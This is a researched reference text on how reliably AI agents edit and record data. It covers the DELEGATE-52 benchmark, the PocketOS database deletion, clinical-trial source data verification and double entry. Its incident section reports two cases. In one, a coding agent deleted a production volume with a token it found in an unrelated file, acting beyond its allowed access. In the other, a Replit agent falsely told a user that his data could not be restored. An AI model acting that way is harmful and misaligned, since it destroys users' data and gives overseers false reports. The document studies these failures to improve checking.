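In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly edits a file that contains its own earlier mistakes. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, with documents such as accounting ledgers, Python programs, recipes, subtitles and sheet music. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document, 5 to 10 editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require. The documents are typically 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

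Researchers would normally need a correct version to grade an edit against. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every task with its reverse. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges these files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

After each round trip, a program written for that type of document extracts the file's contents and scores how closely they match the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. The next pair of tasks then starts from the reconstructed file. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, and nobody corrects the file along the way.

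Laban and colleagues tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of them, and the share of runs with at least one critical failure, which they define as a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
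| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

On average, the best three models lost 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 lost about 50%. These results would have been hard to predict from a short trial, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but ended 16 points apart.

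Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, so most individual runs did not follow the steady decline that the averages suggest. These critical failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one in only 6.5% of first round trips, so an organisation that tried it on two or three edits would probably have seen nothing wrong.

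Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, whereas the strongest did it mostly by altering content. Counting the lines in a ledger can reveal a missing entry but not a wrong amount.

Results varied between domains. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a domain if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models met it, with 17 of the 19 preserving the programs essentially intact. Models generally did better with code and highly structured files than with ordinary prose or specialised formats such as music notation.

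Scores were lower on longer documents, and the difference grew with the number of interactions. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions but 3.6 after 20. Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of the four models tested by between 3 and 8 points.

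When the researchers gave four OpenAI models a basic agent set-up that could read files, write them and run code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per task and processed two to five times as much input as they did without tools. They also often rewrote files themselves instead of using code for precise changes, although GPT-5.4 used code more than the older models did. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published in response to discussion of the paper, cautions that this simplified set-up does not represent commercial systems built for particular kinds of work.

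DELEGATE-52 shows that damage accumulates, but it's weaker evidence that errors produce further errors. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a score of 73, but it would have finished at 55 if it had lost the same proportion of its remaining score in every round trip as in the first. Losses also slowed in a longer test of 100 interactions, though they never stopped, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60. The slowdown may partly be due to repeated tasks, since a task that has already damaged part of a file may do less new damage the next time.

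A study by Laban and colleagues offers some direct evidence that errors lead to other errors. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether models had attempted each instruction. In round trips that scored below 20, it classed about 8% of steps as impossible to carry out. They explain that earlier errors can remove the part of a document that a later task needs.

The round-trip method can't show whether an error occurred in the first edit or in its reversal, and it excludes tasks that have no reverse, such as condensing a report. A model can also score well by making an edit that is incomplete but easy to undo. In about one in six of the steps that GPT-5.4 judged, the model had attempted only part of the instruction, so the scores may be slightly too high. However, Microsoft describes the benchmark in its notes as a stress test with limited human intervention, and points out that many deployed systems check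 the work as they go.

In the main test, a model wrote out in full each file it had changed, so it could damage lines unrelated to its task. An agent that updates one row of a database normally leaves the others alone, so the 25% loss doesn't predict what would happen to a stock database. The result applies more directly to spreadsheets, ledgers kept as text, and the status files and notes that agents rewrite as they work.

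The result is also limited to models available in early 2026. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were only 16 months apart, so newer models probably lose less. But the stronger models in the test still had critical failures, though later and less often, so a low average loss could hide an occasional badly damaged file.

### The PocketOS deletion

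Some agent errors are obvious. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database in a single request that took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data, and did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file.

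Crane contacted Railway, which hosted the database, within ten minutes. The most recent backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

This repair created a new inconsistency. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database but still had accounts with Stripe, which handled their payments, so PocketOS kept billing customers it had no record of. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

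Accounts of the incident conflict partly because Crane published his before the data came back. He wrote that the agent had deleted all the backups stored with the volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also kept disaster backups elsewhere and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. According to Leib's report for ABC News, Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and both he and Railway's chief executive said recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware (2026) shows Monday's date on Crane's post. The deletion caused about two days of serious disruption but no permanent loss of the database.

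In another case that Vanlightly describes, an agent made by Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database and then told him that he couldn't restore it. Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have made the loss permanent.

Even a deletion can be hard to notice if something plausible replaces the lost data. On Railway's support forum, siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that the company's own agent had attached an empty volume in place of one that held 433 mebibytes of data. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo described a similar replacement. Both complaints are unverified, but they point to a real danger, because a program that can't reach its database usually reports an error, while one that finds an empty database may report that there are no bookings.

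PocketOS knew within minutes that something was wrong, and could tell roughly when it had happened and what was missing. The storeroom's staff know none of this about their 12 vials. Their database works normally, and each nightly backup includes the wrong number. If someone discovers the error after three months, restoring the last backup without it would also erase three months of correct entries. Staff would have to correct the delivery record, then find the orders, valuations and settings that depended on it.

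## Comparing the value with its source

Comparing the storeroom's entry of 12 vials with the delivery note would show that the entry is wrong. The equivalent check in clinical trials is source data verification (SDV). Most research on SDV since 2012 suggests that trials do too much of it, but that research concerns data that people had entered fairly accurately, so it doesn't settle how much checking an agent needs.

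### How monitors verify trial data

For each value on the case report form, a monitor has to find the supporting passage in the participant's medical record. If the two differ, the monitor sends the site a query or leaves a handwritten note. The monitor may also read the rest of the record for events that the form omits. In a related task, source data review, the monitor checks whether the records themselves are adequate and whether the site followed the trial's protocol.

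The work is slow and takes some medical knowledge. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013), two experienced data managers verified records from a British trial of prostate cancer treatments. They needed an average of 51 minutes per participant, for about four forms each. They could obtain only 90% of the records they requested and had trouble interpreting some of them.

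Lane and colleagues used a stricter method than usual. Data managers filled in new forms from the records without seeing the original forms, and entered them in a separate database. A monitor who sees the reported value first can more easily accept a passage that seems to match it.

### Corrections in 1,168 trials

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed the history of corrections in 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. It included only trials in which monitors had verified at least 30% of the data. Sites later corrected 3.7% of the values they had entered. Automatic queries from edit checks led to corrections in 1.4% of values, source data verification in 1.1% and other reviews in 1.2%. The figure for source data verification is a median, and it ranged from 0.5% in pharmacokinetic studies, which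 measure how the body processes a drug, to 2.7% in cancer trials.

The database did not record why a site changed a value, so Sheetz and colleagues inferred the reason from the timing. They credited SDV with any correction that a site made while a monitor's SDV query was open. They also credited it with corrections made within a set period after a monitor verified data from the same patient visit, unless another query could explain them. They needed the second rule because handwritten notes leave no trace in the database. This rule can credit SDV with a correction that the site made on its own initiative the day after verification, or miss one that the site made too long after a monitor's note.

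The analysis could not separate critical values from minor ones, or SDV from source data review, so the 1.1% might be mostly trivial dates or might include doses and deaths. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. Three of the ten authors worked for Medidata, the trial software company that supplied the data, and the other seven worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring. TransCelerate, the industry group behind the study, had already proposed a monitoring method that relies less on SDV.

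SDV looks more useful for finding events that sites failed to record. Sites first entered 7.5% of adverse events (harmful events during treatment) within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have entered some of these events anyway, for example after a delayed laboratory result. But edit checks are poor at finding such omissions, because no rule can specify how many adverse events a patient should have.

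A low correction rate can mean that few values were wrong or that the check missed most of the errors. The share of values that a check corrects is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors it catches. SDV would correct 1.1% of values if 1.2% were wrong and monitors caught 90% of them, but also if 5.5% were wrong and monitors caught 20%. To tell which is true, someone has to count the errors that remain after the check.

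### Errors that remain after verification

*Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) covers three large trials. After the database lock, reviewers compared more than 3 million fields from 2,566 participants with the source records and found errors in 0.45% of the fields. Every site had errors. The error rate was 0.27% when monitors had fully verified a participant's data during the trial and 0.53% when they had verified only part of it.

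These results favour the first explanation for the low correction rate, that most of the data were already correct. Full verification left about half as many errors as partial verification, but because errors were rare, monitors had to check about 370 extra values to prevent one error. Andersen and colleagues concluded that full verification was not a meaningful way to improve accuracy.

However, according to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a supplement to a later review, monitors doing "partial" verification still checked every participant's consent, eligibility, first adverse event, serious adverse events and drug supplies. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody checked those items. Monitors also fully verified the first ten participants at each site, when staff may have made more mistakes, so the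 comparison may understate the benefit of full SDV.

The 2024 review *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* found no absolute measurements of SDV's accuracy. Its supplement lists 16 quantitative studies that met the criteria, but they counted different things in different ways, so the reviewers couldn't combine the results. They warn that a sponsor who reduces SDV without knowing what share of errors it catches cannot know how many critical errors will go undetected.

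### Whether the errors changed the results

A trial can tolerate some errors if they don't change its conclusions. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) tested this by analysing both the original data from one trial and a verified version. The trial had recruited 533 patients with advanced cancer at 75 British centres. Near its end, monitors verified all the important data and entered them in a new database.

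The main result was the hazard ratio for overall survival, which compares the death rates of the two treatment groups. It was 1.18 in both versions of the data. The two versions gave different dates of death for 13 patients, and two of those dates were 366 days apart, possibly because someone wrote the wrong year. SDV also found 29 deaths missing from the original data. These errors were spread evenly between the treatment groups, so they barely affected the comparison.

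Tumour response, a secondary outcome, changed more. The odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment fell from 2.45 in the original data to 1.67 in the verified data, though the benefit was statistically significant in both. Most of the difference arose because the two versions included different scans. SDV found 125 scans that the original data lacked, but missed 35 that the original data contained.

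During SDV, the monitors also failed to identify four ineligible patients and recorded one patient as both alive and dead. The dates of death they recorded disagreed with the national death register in 53 cases. Tudur Smith and colleagues estimated that using the register would cost about £2,000, compared with £21,400 for verifying survival at the hospitals. Because the register is independent of the hospitals, it can also include deaths they never recorded.

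Most other studies also found that SDV has little effect on results. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) found only immaterial changes to the outcomes of an ovarian cancer trial. But *Appendix 3* also lists a registry of children's heart operations whose unverified data had missed seven deaths, and an HIV registry where the researchers concluded that the corrections could affect inferences. Registries often have fewer earlier checks than trials, which may explain why SDV found more there.

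### Lighter and heavier monitoring

The best evidence on reducing source data verification (SDV) comes from ADAMON, a German study that randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). Under the extensive plan, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under the risk-adapted plan, they checked every patient's consent but verified other key data only for a sample, typically 20% or 50% of patients, depending on the risks and on whether the site had shown problems. The extensive plan took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

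Independent auditors then looked for major violations of trial rules, such as an unreported serious adverse event. They found at least one for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated that extensive monitoring would reduce the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points, and might not reduce it at all.

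ADAMON also allows a rough estimate of the catch rate that the 2024 review could not find, but only for problems with informed consent. Monitors and auditors each examined consent for the same 1,402 patients. Monitors reported problems for 432, and auditors found problems for another 76. If all the problems were real, the monitors caught 432 of 508, or 85%. The true rate is lower if the auditors also missed some, and a missing signature is probably easier to notice than a wrong laboratory value.

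Of the 432 consent problems that monitors reported, 134 were still uncorrected when the auditors arrived. The study also found no evidence that monitoring prevented new violations, since sites did no better with later patients.

Extensive monitoring did seem to reduce omissions. Among the serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% remained unreported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the lighter plan. This fits the evidence from Sheetz and colleagues that visits prompt sites to add missing events.

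START, an HIV treatment trial with 4,371 patients at 196 sites, randomly assigned sites to receive annual monitoring visits or none. Its researchers concluded that the visits added very little for their cost. But local staff verified data at every site, so START compared different amounts of source data verification and did not test the effect of having none. A 2021 Cochrane review of eight prospective studies concluded, with moderate certainty, that risk-based monitoring was no worse than extensive on-site monitoring at avoiding major and critical problems.

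### Central statistical monitoring

Central statistical monitoring is the main alternative to SDV. A statistician checks the data for unusual patterns without visiting the sites, such as one site reporting far fewer adverse events than the others, or blood pressures that hardly vary between patients. The trial team can then visit that site or ask it for an explanation. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) groups this method with "triggered" monitoring, in which the team visits any site that crosses a preset limit, such as a maximum number of overdue forms.

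Central statistical monitoring can find problems that source data verification (SDV) misses. In a European stroke trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues describe, one site had invented data for 438 patients. Visiting monitors did not notice the fraud, which central monitoring detected first. A fabricated form can match a fabricated chart, but invented numbers rarely vary as real ones do. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes central statistical monitoring as one of the better-supported kinds of monitoring and says it improves several indicators of data quality.

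The evidence for choosing sites by triggers is weaker. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, matched 42 cancer trial sites that had set off several triggers with 42 similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 86% versus 60% when the researchers excluded failures to renew patients' consent, many of which concerned minor changes in side effects. Triggers therefore give some indication of where problems are, but a site that sets off none may still have serious ones.

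The storeroom example shows why central monitoring needs many records. Suppose deliveries average 100 vials with a standard deviation of 40. A single entry of 12 is 2.2 standard deviations below the average, which is too common to stand out among thousands of deliveries. But suppose an agent records boxes instead of vials in a quarter of one supplier's 36 deliveries, making those entries a tenth of the correct values. The supplier's average falls to about 78, more than three standard errors below normal. A statistician could notice this pattern without the delivery notes, but someone would need them to correct the entries.

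International guidance has moved away from checking everything on site. The 1996 version said that on-site monitoring was generally needed. The 2016 revision, which *Monitoring in practice* quotes, called for a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" and accepted central monitoring alone where a sponsor could justify it. Under the current version, ICH E6(R3), monitors may verify a sample of values, but the sponsor must first decide which values are critical enough to include.

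Many trial teams report little about how they make such decisions. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* found that of 386 published protocols that described monitoring, only 19 mentioned a risk assessment. In a small Australian survey, *Exploring Data Quality Management within Clinical Trials* (2018), 7 of 20 respondents still monitored all their data. Only two had set a limit for errors, and neither did further monitoring when errors exceeded it.

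### Whether the trial evidence applies to agents

The trial studies support less source data verification (SDV) where trained staff enter data carefully and edit checks have already removed many mistakes. They don't show that comparison with the source is useless where error rates are higher or unknown. If *p* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that comparison catches, someone must compare 1/(*p* × *c*) values on average to catch one error, so fewer comparisons are needed as the error rate rises.

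Full verification roughly halved the errors in the study by Andersen and colleagues. The table applies that result to two error rates for AI models from earlier in this reference. The 1.9% rate assumes that the median OfficePrism configuration filled ten fields per task, and the 5.1% rate comes from the records of research papers that Nong and colleagues checked.

| Data | Error rate before the check | Values compared per error caught | Error rate after the check |
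|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with partial SDV | 0.53% | About 370 | 0.27% |
| Office agents, ten fields per task | 1.9% | About 110 | 1.0% |
| Model-drafted records of papers | 5.1% | About 40 | 2.6% |

At the highest error rate, each comparison prevents about nine times as many errors as in the trials, but the data would still contain more errors after the check than the trial data did before it. An agent with a high error rate needs a better check than trial monitors provide, or a fix for whatever causes the errors.

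The finding that errors hardly affect trial results also depends on how trials use data. A trial combines hundreds of values into one comparison, where random errors in both groups largely cancel out. The storeroom's reordering program acts on each balance separately, so overstating one drug's balance does not make up for understating another's. The same is true of a patient's allergy list. Agents can also repeat the same error across records, so their errors may not cancel out even in a total.

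Repeated errors are easy to find with a small sample. A faulty default made the same field wrong in 61% of the records that Nong and colleagues checked. Comparing that field with the source in five randomly chosen records would have had a 99% chance of revealing the error at least once.

Detecting rare, scattered errors requires much larger samples. If a reviewer compares *n* values and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that an agent meets the common trial limit of 50 errors per 10,000 fields, the reviewer therefore has to check about 600 values and find no errors, or more values if errors cluster. The organisation should repeat the sample when it changes the model, the software around it or the type of document, since each can change the error rate.

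An organisation can distinguish critical data from other data, as clinical trials do. It might compare every drug quantity and patient identity with the source, but only a sample of delivery times. But trials sample largely because human verification is expensive. If software can open the source and compare the value for a few cents, the organisation may be able to check every value.

### How an automated comparison works

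In the agent version of SDV, a separate program or model reopens the source, finds the passage that should support the recorded value, and compares the two. It reports a match, a mismatch or no support. In the storeroom example, it would find "12 boxes of 10 vials", look up the database's unit, calculate 120 vials and reject the entry of 12. It can do this before the commit, whereas a trial monitor usually arrives weeks after the entry.

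The checker needs the original note, not the first agent's account of it. If it reads only a summary that says "12 vials received", it will approve the mistake. The checker may also do better if it works out its own value before it sees the recorded one, as Lane and colleagues had their data managers do.

A simple program can do part of this comparison. Nong and colleagues linked values in their records to passages in the papers, and used a mechanical check to confirm that 386 figures appeared in the papers cited for them. This kind of check can catch a number that a model invented. But it would pass the storeroom's incorrect 12, which appears on the delivery note, and might flag the correct 120, which doesn't.

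What the comparison catches depends on what the checker looks at.

| Kind of wrong write | What the checker needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| Misread source | The original passage and the database's unit |
| Incomplete data from a tool | The complete source, because the same tool may return the same partial result |
| Right value in the wrong record or field | The name or code in the source as well as the value |
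| Wrong type or format | The value as the database stored it, not as the agent sent it |
| Duplicate | Other records that come from the same source |
| Missing entry | A list of sources that should each have a record |

To catch duplicates and missing entries, the checker has to count records as well as compare values. Trial monitoring also appears most useful for finding these errors, since an adverse event that a site never recorded has no value to verify.

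A checker can't always find the source passage for a value. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, uses a model to extract claims from a report and trace them to their evidence. This procedure covered about 91% of the claims it should have been able to verify. A similar check on an agent's writes should mark the values it misses as unchecked, because a reader could otherwise take the absence of a warning to mean that a value matched its source.

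The source can also be out of date. If the supplier sends a corrected delivery note, a value that matches the old one is wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines this problem using answers that cite clauses that newer ones have replaced. The study compares seven AI reviewers with a simple lookup that uses no language model and flags every clause marked as replaced. The researchers also delete some of the links between old and new clauses, because a lookup can't find a replacement that nobody recorded.

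### Tests of AI models as checkers

In an early test reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare a table of extracted data with ten source documents. The model found only two of the 39 errors the researchers had planted in the table.

The checker approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and did not notice that the contents of whole rows and columns had been swapped. It also cited page numbers to support wrong entries. Of four random sentences that the researchers had inserted, it recognised one as unrelated to the source, and for two of the others it named pages that supposedly contained them. A page reference from a checker is therefore not evidence that the checker found the passage, so a program should open the page and confirm that the words are there.

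The model also questioned entries that were right. Before planting the errors, the researchers asked it to review the original table, in which a second person had found no significant errors. It suggested 53 corrections or additions, and the researchers considered 12 of them potentially useful.

This is weak evidence about current checkers. The test, run in autumn 2024, used a single model and gave it the documents in batches of five with long general instructions. The researchers chose not to optimise the method. Asking the model about one value and one passage at a time would probably have worked better.

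A newer test had the opposite result. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) used two AI judges, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, to check records that language models had extracted from companies' financial disclosures. The judges rejected all 90 records in which the researcher had planted a defect. By the same 3/*n* rule, they probably catch at least 97% of such defects. But these were clear-cut errors, and the judges might not do as well with subtle ones. The model, the documents and the task all differed from the 2025 test, so we can't credit the improvement to the model alone.

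A strict checker can also produce false alarms. In the study, about 45% of the real records were correct under the extracting model's instructions, but only 36% passed the judge's stricter criteria, so at least a fifth of the records that followed the instructions would have failed the check. In the storeroom, an agent and a checker with different rules for recording damaged vials would constantly disagree, even if both read every note correctly. They should work from the same written definition of each field.

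*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used in Portugal to check about 80,000 claims for home energy improvements, each with an average of 11 documents. GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice total, and the system compared them with the values the applicant had entered. It marked matching items as needing no verification and sent the rest to a human reviewer. It also sent reviewers the documents whose formats it couldn't read, about 10% of the total.

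The team tested the system on about 7,000 fields from 200 claims. Its output was accurate for 88% of them, and most of the other 12% had minor faults or false alarms that a reviewer could easily recognise. Reviewers could skip the manual check for about 76% of fields. Processing a claim cost an average of 9 cents and took 90 seconds. After the system was introduced, reviewers' productivity rose by 20%, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, although other changes in that period could have contributed.

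Marques and colleagues report that missed errors were rare among 7,000 fields. They call these errors "false positives" because, in their terms, a positive result is a match. Their rarity among all fields doesn't show what share of the actual errors the system missed. If 70 fields contained errors and the system missed 35, it would have missed errors in only 0.5% of all fields, but that would be half of the errors. An organisation that wants to let matching values through without review needs to know the share of errors missed.

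The Portuguese team also considered false alarms when choosing its model, because these created extra work for reviewers. For writes that other programs will act on immediately, a missed error may do more harm than several false alarms. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) describes a way to adjust this balance. People label a small set of extracted values as right or wrong, and the system trains classifiers on these labels to predict whether each new value is correct. It then sends doubtful values to a group of stronger models or to a person. An organisation could have the system flag drug quantities at a lower level of doubt than delivery times.

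Planting errors is a practical way to measure a checker's catch rate, because the organisation knows how many there are to find. The errors need to resemble real mistakes, since a checker that catches a quantity of minus 500 may still approve a plausible wrong one, such as the storeroom's 12. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test based on financial documents, used a model to filter out errors that didn't suit their context and had five experts review the rest. The storeroom could test its checker on copies of old delivery records, with boxes entered as vials, two similar drug codes swapped and some deliveries left out.

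## Entering the data twice

A second agent could read the storeroom's delivery note and record the quantity without seeing the first agent's entry. If one agent enters 12 vials and the other enters 120, a program can hold the write until someone checks the note. If the correct quantity is 120 but both agents enter 12, the entries match and the wrong number goes into the database.

In double entry for clinical trials, two typists enter the same data and a third person settles any differences. Two typists rarely hit the same wrong key in the same field, so comparing their entries catches most slips. If two agents both misunderstand a delivery note, they may well make the same mistake, which a comparison would miss. The value of a second entry depends mainly on how often that happens.

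### Error rates by entry method

Garza and colleagues collected error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 on clinical studies and registries. They removed nine extreme results and pooled the rest by the method used to produce the data. One method was optical scanning, in which software reads the marks or characters on a paper form.

| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
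|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% | 70–2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% | 2–358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% | 4–650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% | 4–33 |

Abstraction has more than 20 times the error rate of single entry. Suppose staff make 657 errors per 10,000 fields when they abstract the values for a study, and one typist then adds another 29. Replacing single entry with double entry would remove about 15 of these 686 errors, or 2%. This estimate is rough, because in some of the abstraction studies staff typed values straight into a database, so the 657 already includes some typing errors. But most of the errors arise when someone interprets the record, and typing the result twice doesn't correct them.

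The pooled rates have serious limits. Only 8 of the 93 papers included a comparison, and most of the others reported the error rate of one study. A team that uses double entry may also be more careful in other ways, so the second typist may not account for all of the drop from 0.29% to 0.14%. Researchers are probably more willing to publish low error rates than high ones, and they count fields in different ways. The review also covers only the period before web-based entry became common. Programmed checks during entry would probably reduce the abstraction errors in newer systems.

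The review's own data extraction was somewhat inconsistent. One person extracted the error rates from the papers, then repeated the work on a tenth of the papers at least a year later. Agreement between the two rounds was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors.

These problems make the exact rates doubtful but are unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference between abstraction and typing. An agent's work is closer to abstraction, since it has to interpret its source and seldom makes typing errors.

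### Typing the same form twice

Double entry works very well for copying marks from a clear form. In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) compared three ways of entering 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish patients with hip replacements. Single entry produced eight errors in 21,608 check-box fields (3.70 per 10,000), while double entry and an optical scanner produced one each (0.46 per 10,000).

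These rates look low partly because a question with three boxes counts as three fields. Per 10,000 questions, single entry produced about 17 errors and double entry about 2. Paulsen and colleagues also treated a value as correct whenever all three methods agreed, so they would have missed any error that all three shared.

One item asked patients to write a number from 0 to 100 by hand. In 297 digit fields, single entry made two errors (67 per 10,000), double entry made one (34 per 10,000) and scanning made three (101 per 10,000). These are too few errors to rank the methods, but handwriting was clearly harder than check boxes. The scanning software passed 20% of the handwritten answers to a human operator, compared with about 2% or less of the check-box answers, so the scanning results include some human help.

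According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, earlier research found double entry far better at reducing errors than checking the data by eye or reading it aloud. It was still better when one person typed everything twice. This makes sense for typing errors, since someone who types 7 instead of 8 is unlikely to do so again in the same field. Double entry is less reassuring when a model misreads "12 boxes of 10 vials" as 12 vials, because it may make the same mistake every time.

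Researchers have long disagreed about whether trials need to enter all their data twice. Day, Fayers and Harvey (1998), in *Double data entry: what value, what price?*, added artificial digit errors to a trial's blood pressure data and found that simple range checks caught those large enough to affect the results. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposed typing the data once and verifying only a sample of records. In the Kato-Katz report's four trials of a worm treatment, double entry reduced errors but had little effect on the estimates of infection or of how well the drug worked.

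Barchard and Pace (2011) warn in *Preventing human error* that a single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero. Small datasets are more vulnerable to a single error than large trials, and so are storeroom records when each number is acted on separately.

### Reading the source twice

Systematic reviews are a closer comparison with agents. Reviewers extract results from published papers, which means finding the right number, recognising what it measures and sometimes converting it. In double extraction, two people do all of this separately.

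Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found error rates of up to 50% in the few studies available. In one of these studies, half of the systematic reviews contained errors, and about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error. In another study, the least experienced extractors made errors in about 26% of items and the most experienced in about 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

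Only one study in the review compared two independent extractions with the quicker method, in which a second person verifies the first person's work. In that study, which used 30 trials, independent extraction produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues give the difference in errors as 21.7%, but they call it a risk difference in the text and a relative difference in the table. The two methods led to nearly the same pooled treatment effects.

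Checking data a second time can leave many errors uncorrected. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis (2024)*, 100 postgraduate students extracted data from trials of drugs and of other treatments. Counted per study, the error rate was 65% for drug trials and 60% for the others. A double-checking step lowered these rates to 45% and 40%, a reduction of about a third. Because this step came after the first extraction, the study doesn't cleanly test two people extracting data independently. But it shows how poorly a check can work when the source is hard to interpret.

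Better instructions can reduce errors before any second reading. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, describe a study of newborns exposed to opioids, with about 1,800 cases at 30 US sites. Abstractors received training and a guide listing where in the medical record to look for each value, with second and third choices if it wasn't there. Throughout the study, other staff re-abstracted a sample of more than 200 cases. The error rate was 2.57% among fields that contained a value, or 1.04% when empty fields were included.

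Both rates are well below the pooled 6.57%, although the study had no control group and its records may have been easier to abstract. The more useful lesson for agents is that Garza and colleagues rewrote instructions when the second abstraction revealed they were ambiguous. In the storeroom, a field called "quantity received" could be read as a count of boxes or of vials, and renaming it "vials received" might prevent more errors than a second agent would catch.

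### How many errors remain

A wrong value survives double entry if the second entry is also wrong and has the same wrong value. If whoever settles the differences never makes a mistake, the residual error rate is

*p* × P(second is wrong, given first is wrong) × P(same wrong value, given both are wrong)

where *p* is the error rate of the first entry. The table applies this to two pairs of agents, using invented inputs. Every agent has an error rate of 2%. In the nearly independent pair, the second agent is wrong in 2% of the cases where the first is wrong, and 10% of these double errors have the same value. In the pair of similar models, the two probabilities are 40% and 60%.

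| Per 10,000 values | Nearly independent entries | Two similar models |
|---|---|---|
| First entry wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Both entries wrong | 4 | 80 |
| Both wrong with the same value (residual errors) | 0.4 | 48 |
| Differences to settle | 396 | 272 |

Double entry removes 76% of the first agent's errors when the two models are similar, and 99.8% in the other case. The similar models therefore leave 120 times as many errors, although each agent's own accuracy is the same in both cases.

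The similar models also produce fewer differences to settle, so an organisation that judged its system by the agents' agreement rate would prefer the worse pair. In the nearly independent pair, the first entry was right in about half of the differences, so independence also means more false alarms.

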